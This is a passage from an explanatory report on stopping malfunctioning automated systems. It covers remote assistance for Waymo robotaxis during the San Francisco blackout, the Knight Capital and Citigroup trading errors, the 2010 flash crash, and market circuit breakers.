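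Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a fuller account. The city replied with its own records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
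| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests from cars rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with self-driving cars | SFMTA |

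The city's records are consistent with a shortage of remote help, but they show that the trouble started before the 5 p.m. surge and continued after the suspension. Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not free cars already stuck. Some of the earlier problems may have had other causes, since a car can block a fire engine for reasons unrelated to a dark traffic signal.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The 829 Waymo cars that entered the area averaged almost two stops each. Some accounts mistake the stops for separate cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, makes a similar mistake. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and a company spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's crews and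 tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times.

The 1,593 stops are an imperfect measure of how badly remote assistance failed. They include some caused by ordinary traffic jams and leave out waits of less than two minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo also declined to tell city supervisors how long stopped cars had blocked traffic, so it is unclear whether a typical stop lasted closer to two minutes or forty.

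The hotline for emergency crews was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A firefighter could therefore be standing beside a stopped car and still be unable to reach anyone who could move it. According to SFMTA, emergency workers moved a car themselves at least four times.

### Waiting in the road as a fallback state

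Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they lose their connection, but in San Francisco they were waiting for an answer from a remote assistant. Waymo told the commission that its cars wait at such an intersection until an assistant handles the request, so they were operating with a human in the loop. Waiting kept the cars out of a dangerous intersection, but it also blocked traffic and an ambulance.

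A time limit on unanswered requests could help, much as a watchdog stops a robot that has lost its radio signal. When the limit expired, the car would have to find a place to pull over without advice. Aurora says its trucks must stay safe if an assistant fails to respond "for whatever reason", and gives pulling off the freeway as an example. However, a car in gridlock may have nowhere to pull over.

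Smith questions whether a car paused in a traffic lane has reached a safe condition. Companies call their robotaxis level 4, meaning that the car reaches a safe condition without a person having to take over. In Smith's view, a car that simply stops in a lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over. He wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe condition.

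In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the stoppages an "operational management failure" and said they did not appear to be a software failure. The two are hard to separate, because Waymo had programmed its cars to ask for confirmation during its early deployment and had not adapted this practice to a much larger fleet. As a result, its staff could not keep up with the requests.

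Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars there send fewer requests for help, and an alert warns staff when requests about traffic lights that have lost power rise suddenly. The company has also given its hotline staff more training. These changes should help in another blackout, but an earthquake or a network failure might cause the cars different problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges.

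### New rules on remote help

No federal standard covers remote assistance. After publishing his findings, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and said he was working on a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

In April 2026 California adopted rules that set qualification and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants must hold a driver's licence, but only remote drivers need a special permit. The original proposal would have required a permit for both. The school bus case suggests that the lighter requirement may underestimate assistants' influence over the car, since one wrong word from an assistant set a stationary car moving.

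From July 2026, a separate California law, AB 1777, requires companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. It also requires that a remote operator be able to immobilize a car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This is a full override, because the operator can act without first receiving a request from the car. But an operator who is not watching the car will usually need a call from someone at the scene, so the 30-second limit matters as much as the stop command.

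San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reports.

The April rules also require companies to report how long an immobilized car blocked a lane and whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle. However, a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Under that definition, Waymo would have been exempt from reporting more than 96% of its long stops during the blackout, including any in which a car waited half an hour for an assistant and then drove on by itself. The utilities commission collects data on every stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without help, but Waymo treats its quarterly figures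 as confidential.

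## Two trading errors that people stopped too late

A faulty trading program keeps buying and selling while staff look for the fault, whereas a robotaxi waiting for remote help usually stands still. In August 2012 a program at the American broker Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but sold $1.4 billion in 14 minutes. The people who stopped these errors had access to the systems throughout.

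### Old code in Knight's order router

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed U.S. shares. Its SMARS order router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, investigated what went wrong, and most of the details here come from its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

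The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter made Power Peg stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if an order had activated Power Peg, it would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

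In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program aimed at small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work. When the NYSE program began on August 1, orders with the flag ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

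The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., when Knight's system began emailing staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. Anyone who read the first one would have known which function was faulty and had 89 minutes to investigate, but the error may not have looked urgent because Knight no longer used that function.

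### Forty-five minutes of attempted repairs

Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. Other employees and NYSE officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012). Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that gives the time of the first phone call.

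| Time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sends the first of 97 emails | SEC |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and Power Peg starts sending orders | SEC |
| About 9:35 a.m. | NYSE officials phone Knight | Slashdot |
| 9:58 a.m. | NYSE trading volume peaks at six times the recent average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The faulty orders have stopped, and volume is almost normal | SEC; Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |

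Knight's technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the router stayed connected to the market, but staff did not use the 97 emails. The account that received the unwanted shares also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The screen they used to monitor positions lagged under the heavy volume and showed inaccurate figures. Staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*.

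One attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working correctly, a natural step because the code was new that morning. Customer orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC does not give the time of this step or list the other attempted repairs. The peak in volume at 9:58 would fit a failed repair shortly before, but that is only a guess.

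It is also unclear who finally stopped the orders. The SEC writes that Knight stopped sending them, but the Wall Street Journal's sources said the NYSE called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

### What each second cost

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. In its press release, the SEC (2013) says that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill them. In the settlement itself, the SEC counts 4 million completed trades, so the number of orders may have been higher. On the lower figure, the average rate was

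4,000,000 orders / 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,480 orders per second

The table applies this rate to different human delays, assuming that the 397 million shares and the $460 million loss were spread evenly over the 45 minutes.

| Delay | Orders sent | Shares traded | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 1,480 | 147,000 | $170,000 |
| 10 seconds | 14,800 | 1.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 60 seconds | 89,000 | 8.8 million | $10 million |
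| 5 minutes | 444,000 | 44 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | 397 million | $460 million |

Knight probably lost less than this in the first seconds, since trading on the NYSE during the first minute was only 12% above its recent average. The loss per second is also a simplification, because the total depended on the price Knight got when it later sold the shares.

No human could have stopped the first thousand orders, but the losses accumulated gradually, so even a late stop would have prevented most of them. Assuming the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router when the NYSE phoned at 9:35 would have limited the loss to about $51 million, a ninth of the actual figure.

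Few of the trades could be undone. The NYSE cancelled only those at prices at least 30% away from the price at the start of trading, which affected six of the 140 stocks it reviewed, Bloomberg News reports. Knight asked the SEC to exempt it from taking on so many of the mistaken trades but did not get the exemption, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that Knight later put the loss at $461.1 million and took a further charge of $143 million for damage to its brand and competitive position.

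### Stopping before diagnosing

Knight's staff could reach the system during the incident, since they were able to remove software from its servers. They spent most of the time diagnosing the problem. They had to know which code was running on which server to repair the router, but to stop it they needed to know only that Knight was rapidly buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered.

Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that executives typically have a simple command that halts trading immediately. It is not clear whether Knight had one for this router. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such incidents and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

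The router normally accounted for at least 1% of all trading in listed U.S. shares, and disconnecting it would have forced customers' orders to wait or go elsewhere. Losses of $10 million a minute would easily have justified that disruption, but nobody at Knight had that figure, and the monitoring screen was unreliable. A rule written in advance, such as "disconnect if positions exceed this amount and nobody can explain them within a minute", would have spared staff from weighing the disruption against the losses during the emergency.

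### The market access rule

Knight's $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares was low enough, but nothing blocked new orders once the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, so whoever was watching had to know the number.

By the end, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. If these positions had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, or in about 16 seconds at a twentieth of that pace. A limit that automatically blocked orders at that level would therefore have stopped the router before the NYSE could phone. Another part of Knight already had a similar control, which shut down certain trading strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

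American law already required such a control. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have systems that block duplicate orders, orders whose price or size indicates an error, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

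Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied with the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on data from a weekend test. It fixed the system involved without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

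### Kill switches at the exchanges

After the Knight incident, the Industry Working Group, made up of exchanges, brokers and investors, proposed a second layer of protection in *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012). The existing pauses for single stocks had not stopped Knight in time because most prices had not moved far enough to trigger them. The group wanted each exchange to track every broker's exposure, calculated by adding the sizes of the broker's net positions in each stock, whether bought or sold short. A broker that has bought $600 of one stock and sold short $400 of another has an exposure of $1,000.

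The exchange would warn a broker that was approaching its limit, and the broker could raise the limit if it had a good reason. If the broker exceeded the limit, the exchange would automatically end the broker's trading session. Trading would resume only after an authorized person at the broker had confirmed by voice that it should. The group's preliminary data suggested that this would have helped in recent incidents.

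A net limit can miss a program that loses money by repeatedly buying and selling the same stock, because its net position stays small. The group was also considering limits on trading volume, which could catch this. Each exchange would see only its own trades, so a broker could stay within every exchange's limit while taking on far too much in total. A limit inside the firm, applied before orders leave, can cover orders to all the exchanges.

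Participants at an SEC meeting in October 2012 agreed on the idea of kill switches but not on how to build them, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*. SEC chair Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better. The panelists preferred several layers, with time for the broker to explain itself before the switch acted. They had reason to worry about false alarms, which would cut off a healthy firm and its customers. But at Knight's average rate of loss, each minute allowed for an explanation would have cost $10 million.

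Exchanges had begun to install kill switches by December 2012 (Flanagan, 2012). In June 2014, Harvard law professor Hal Scott was still urging regulators to consider making them mandatory (Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, 2014).

### A $58 million order entered as $444 billion

Citigroup's London broker had many more automatic controls than Knight when one of its traders made a typing error on 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system processed this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, and created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The main account of what followed is the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

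A missing price made the mistake harder to see. The trader checked the order in a field that normally shows the quantity multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the second British regulator to fine the firm, reports that 65 came from hard blocks, limits that a trader cannot override, and 646 from soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. Both kinds appeared in the same list, which showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

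The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the total, so even a trader who read that far would have learned little from it. Most of the other warnings were about individual stocks, for example that an order was above $50 million. The average order in a $58 million sale of 349 stocks is about $166,000, so a trader who read even one of these warnings carefully might have realized that something was wrong.

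A short confirmation box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A likely reason for the click, which the poor layout does not explain, is the habit of approving prompts without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this habit among users of software agents.

### What the automatic controls stopped

The FCA's figures account for almost all of the $444 billion:

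| What happened | Number of stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard blocks cancelled the orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept the orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended the orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The orders stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

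The hard blocks cancelled every order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and the trading system rejected seven more. Together, this kept $255 billion from reaching the market. Stopping those seven was partly luck, because the system rejected them for missing data and because markets were closed for the holiday, not for their size.

Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on orders above a set total value, which was $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such block. The FCA concluded that one would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached the trading system.

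The trading algorithm also limited the damage, although this was not its purpose. It divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so when the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. If it had sent everything to the market at once, cancelling 14 minutes later would have achieved very little.

### Fourteen minutes to cancel

| Time | Event |
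| --- | --- |
| 08:48 | The team that monitors the desk's trades hands over to another team because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | The trader dismisses the soft warnings |
| 08:56:40 | Selling begins; within six seconds the system generates 284 alerts about large orders |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a risk screen and sees an unexpected position |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
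| 09:31 | A second monitoring team sends an email about the alerts |

The override came 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the selling began. About three-quarters of that time passed before the trader noticed the error, and noticing it depended partly on chance. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader had opened the risk screen to check a junior colleague's work. The screen should have shown that the desk was about $1.1 billion long, meaning it would gain if prices rose. Instead, the desk was $800 million short and rapidly selling more.

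Finding the mistake and cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes. If the $800 million consisted entirely of mistaken sales, over 40% of the $1.4 billion was sold during those minutes. Rules for such firms require "kill functionality" that cancels all open orders immediately. The FCA does not explain why the trader still needed several attempts to cancel the order.

The monitoring staff were slower than the trader. The team covering that morning usually watched clients' orders, and it did not pass on the 284 alerts. They saw the market fall, phoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. They learned that the cause was their own firm's order only after the trader had cancelled it.

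The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent its email 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and waited four hours before following up. If selling had continued at the same average rate until the email, Citigroup would have sold about $3.5 billion.

An index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says the order coincided with the fall but does not claim it was the only cause. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

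### Hard limits and dismissible warnings

Knight's staff noticed their problem within minutes but spent about 40 more trying to repair it, so a rule about when to disconnect would have helped them most. A better alarm would have helped Citigroup most, because its trader took ten minutes to notice the error and less than four to act. But only automatic controls were fast enough to prevent a bad trade. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion before any shares were sold. Warnings that relied on a person failed at both firms. Knight's staff left 97 emails unread, and Citigroup's trader dismissed 646 soft warnings and a confirmation box.

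These two cases show that a firm should not rely on warnings alone when an error could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They cannot show how often warnings fail, because when a warning prompts a trader to cancel a mistaken order, there is no loss or investigation, and the success goes unrecorded.

A hard limit works only if it is low enough. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock let 291 of the 349 orders through. Within two weeks of the incident, the firm reduced it to $250 million and gave the London desk a $4 billion limit on the total. The $4 billion limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell, and it would not block a mistaken order for $1.4 billion, the amount actually sold. The lower limit per stock might block such an order if much of it was in a few large companies.

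Lower limits would block more legitimate trades, and firms may respond by loosening them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved more than 5% after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the firm raised the threshold to 15%, and it did not review it until after the 2022 error. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. False stops on the mine conveyor similarly tempt people to bypass the safety system.

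People can also undo the effect of a hard limit by restarting what it stopped. In May 2018 Citigroup tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent 2 million shares of it back to the exchange. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the monitoring system did not link related orders, and the trader had not told the staff that the two belonged together.

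## Automatic pauses in financial markets

Limits inside a firm can stop that firm's mistaken orders, but prices can also collapse when programs at many firms react to one another, even if each program works as designed. No single firm can stop such a crash, so exchanges use circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically pause or limit trading when prices move too far.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell huge quantities but hold very little for long. Many are market makers, whose programs offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the U.S. futures regulator, explains. By 2010, trading already took place in microseconds, or millionths of a second, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). If a program takes 100 microseconds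 to react, for example, it can react 16,000 times in the 1.6 seconds a driver needs to react once.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and one contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC reconstructed the crash in a final report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes.

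Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m., unfilled orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who probably bought the first of these contracts, begin to sell; the price falls about 3% |
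| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most individual stocks are back at normal prices |

The fund company wanted to protect its shares against a fall in the market. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell that many in a similar earlier sale, which it carried out partly by hand and with attention to price.

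The volume target created a feedback loop. If 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the program sells 18,000, even though no new buyers have arrived. Something similar happened just before the pause, when high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then the orders waiting to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

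Buyers also withdrew from individual stocks. As prices fell, safety controls at many firms paused their trading programs until staff could check whether the prices were real, how much their firm could lose and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms left the market completely, and some that switched to trading by hand could not keep up with almost ten times the usual volume.

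With so few buyers left, some sell orders met placeholder bids of a penny, which market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Shares in Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and recovered to $39.51 by 2:50, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recount in *The Flash Crash* (2016). The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, so a sale at half the 2:40 price still stood.

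### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected to the report's emphasis on the fund company. It pointed out that the fund company accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

These figures are compatible with the official account, because contracts that traders pass back and forth inflate the total volume. If we leave out the firms that bought and resold within minutes, sellers sold just over 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, and buyers took only about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000 of the 80,000. Without it, buying and selling would have been roughly in balance, assuming everyone else had acted the same way.

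The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used exchange records that identify the account behind each trade. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved, which left slower traders to accept a worse price. The official report drew partly on an early version of this analysis, so the two are not independent.

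In 2015 the U.S. government blamed another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from London, and accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini's orders millisecond by millisecond, including those that never led to a trade. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, as the accusation implied, but at prices far from the market. Orders that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They therefore consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and they find the official explanation consistent with the data. They cannot rule out that some firm's program detected his orders and stopped trading in response.

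### What the five seconds changed

Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME's software checked whether the latest trade would start a chain of these sales that carried the price beyond a fixed range, which for the E-mini was 6 points, or about 0.6%. If so, it paused trading before the chain could run, without having to identify a cause. It had already done this several times during the financial crisis in the fall of 2008.

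The five-second trading pause on May 6 took effect without a decision by any official. During the pause, traders and their programs could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Sellers could withdraw and buyers could gather without the price falling further. An alert trader can cancel an order in five seconds but cannot work out why a market is crashing, so programs probably supplied most of the new orders.

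Just before the pause, traders were exchanging about 3,700 contracts every second. If they had continued at that pace for another five seconds, they would have exchanged nearly $1 billion of contracts and the price would have dropped by another 0.6%.

The price hit its low for the day at the moment of the pause, which is good evidence that the pause helped. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that traders returned because they could trust the market data again. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later during the crash. Shortly after the pause, when the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and add that the pause may have been necessary for the data problem to clear. The two events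 were too close together to tell from their timing which mattered more.

### Price limits for single stocks

In June 2010 the exchanges began to pause any S&P 500 stock whose price changed by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with limit up–limit down, which stops trades at extreme prices from happening at all, as the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) explains. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out how it works:

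1. Two central data processors average each stock's trades over the previous five minutes. They update this reference price after 30 seconds only if it would change by at least 1%.
2. They set an upper and a lower limit around the reference price, and the exchanges prevent trades outside these limits.
3. If the lowest offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the highest offer to buy rises to the upper one, the stock enters a limit state for 15 seconds.
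4. If traders have not accepted or cancelled the orders at the limit by then, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

The distance from the reference price to each limit depends on the stock:

| Previous closing price | Large companies and widely traded funds | Other stocks and funds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

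A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the allowed range is twice as wide for large companies' stocks and for low-priced stocks.

The limits take effect at once, while the two waiting periods give programs and people different amounts of time to respond. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 11 pauses for every 100 limit states. Most limit states therefore ended within 15 seconds, too soon for anyone to investigate them properly. When one led to a pause, staff had five minutes to check for news or a faulty program. Pauses averaged 43 a day, mostly in smaller companies' stocks.

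The automatic pause does not cover every breakdown. No limit state begins if the highest offer to buy falls below the lower limit while the lowest offer to sell stays above it, even though nobody is willing to buy at a permitted price. The same is true if the lowest offer to sell rises above the upper limit while the highest offer to buy stays below it, so nobody is willing to sell at a permitted price. The stock's main exchange may pause trading in either case but does not have to. Stocks and funds entered one of these two conditions more than a million times in 2025, and some stayed there for much of a day.

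People will also decide when to halt overnight trading. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows price limits between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., and the exchanges expect to introduce them on December 6, 2026. For most stocks the limits are 20% from recent prices, and there is no automatic pause. A stock's main exchange can halt trading for the rest of the night if it sees a problem. Until trading is halted, the limits prevent trades at the most extreme prices but still allow large losses.

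### Halts of the whole market

A separate rule halts all U.S. stock trading if the S&P 500 falls too far below its previous close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. These levels date from 2012, and Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers* lists the same levels for futures contracts expiring in June 2025.

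The exchanges have had trouble choosing the levels that trigger a halt, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They introduced the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 22.6% in one day. In October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading, and SEC staff considered the trigger far too sensitive. The exchanges then raised the first level to 10%. During the flash crash the Dow fell about 9%, so no market-wide halt began, and the exchanges then lowered the level to 7%.

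The current rule has halted the market four times, all in March 2020 as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

A computer compared the index with the 7% level every second and sent a message when the index crossed it. The stock exchanges then halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds. CME did not receive this data feed, so its staff halted the related futures by hand. On each of the four days, the staff knew what to do and were already on a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange had opened before the index reached that level. They still needed about a minute after each trigger, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

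A one-minute delay in pausing trading did little damage in March 2020, but in the 2010 flash crash, E-mini S&P 500 futures fell 1.7% in the last 15 seconds before the pause. At that rate, a one-minute delay would have added almost 7 percentage points to the fall.

### Whether pauses calm prices

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared 195 pauses in single stocks on the Nasdaq exchange with 1,755 large price moves in the same stocks from January 2009 to May 2010, before the pause rule existed. They measured how trading changed in the hour before and the hour after each pause, and subtracted the changes around the matching earlier moves. What remained was their estimate of the rule's effect:

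| Measure | Before the pause | After the pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volatility | Higher for about 30 minutes | About twice as high for about 30 minutes |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | About 10% wider | About 20% wider for an hour |
| Size of orders near the best price | About 25% larger | Slightly larger |

On these figures, pauses made prices more erratic and trading more expensive, but they also tended to end a price's run in one direction. During a pause, traders placed orders against the trend, and these orders were a good predictor of the price afterwards. The orders converged on a new price early in the pause, so Hautsch and Horvath suspect that having a pause matters more than its exact length.

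The comparison may overstate the harm. Under the first version of the rule, a stock paused only after a 10% change, while the earlier moves only had to exceed 5%. Stocks that move further are likely to be more volatile with or without a pause. Brogaard and Roshak, cited by Hautsch and Horvath, found that pauses made extreme price moves smaller, although prices then reacted too little to new information.

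Studies of March 2020 also reach mixed conclusions. The MWCB Working Group, whose members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and prices normally fluctuate most in the morning, so they would probably have steadied somewhat without the halts.

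*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study on the website of the exchanges' trade body, found that returns steadied and trading became cheaper after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility and wider price gaps immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen most. Both findings could be right if markets were volatile in the first minutes after reopening and calmer later.

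The S&P 500 fell below the 7% level again after all four halts, but this does not mean that the halts failed. Hautsch and Horvath cite research on New York trading halts from 1974 to 1988, which found that prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts caused by news and to reverse after halts caused by an imbalance of orders. The flash crash was mainly an imbalance, and prices recovered within minutes. In March 2020, investors had real reasons to value companies less, which no pause could remove. According to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), the first two halts may at least have slowed the slide.

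### The rush to sell before a halt

Critics of circuit breakers argue that traders who see a halt coming will hurry to sell before it starts, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a model that MIT Sloan describes, investors know that they won't be able to adjust their holdings during a halt. As the market nears the threshold, prices become more volatile and the chance of a halt rises faster and faster.

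Evidence from single stocks gives this some support, since Hautsch and Horvath found extra volatility in the half hour before a pause. They also found larger orders waiting near the best price, apparently because some traders were more willing to trade against the trend when they knew a pause would protect them from an extreme fall.
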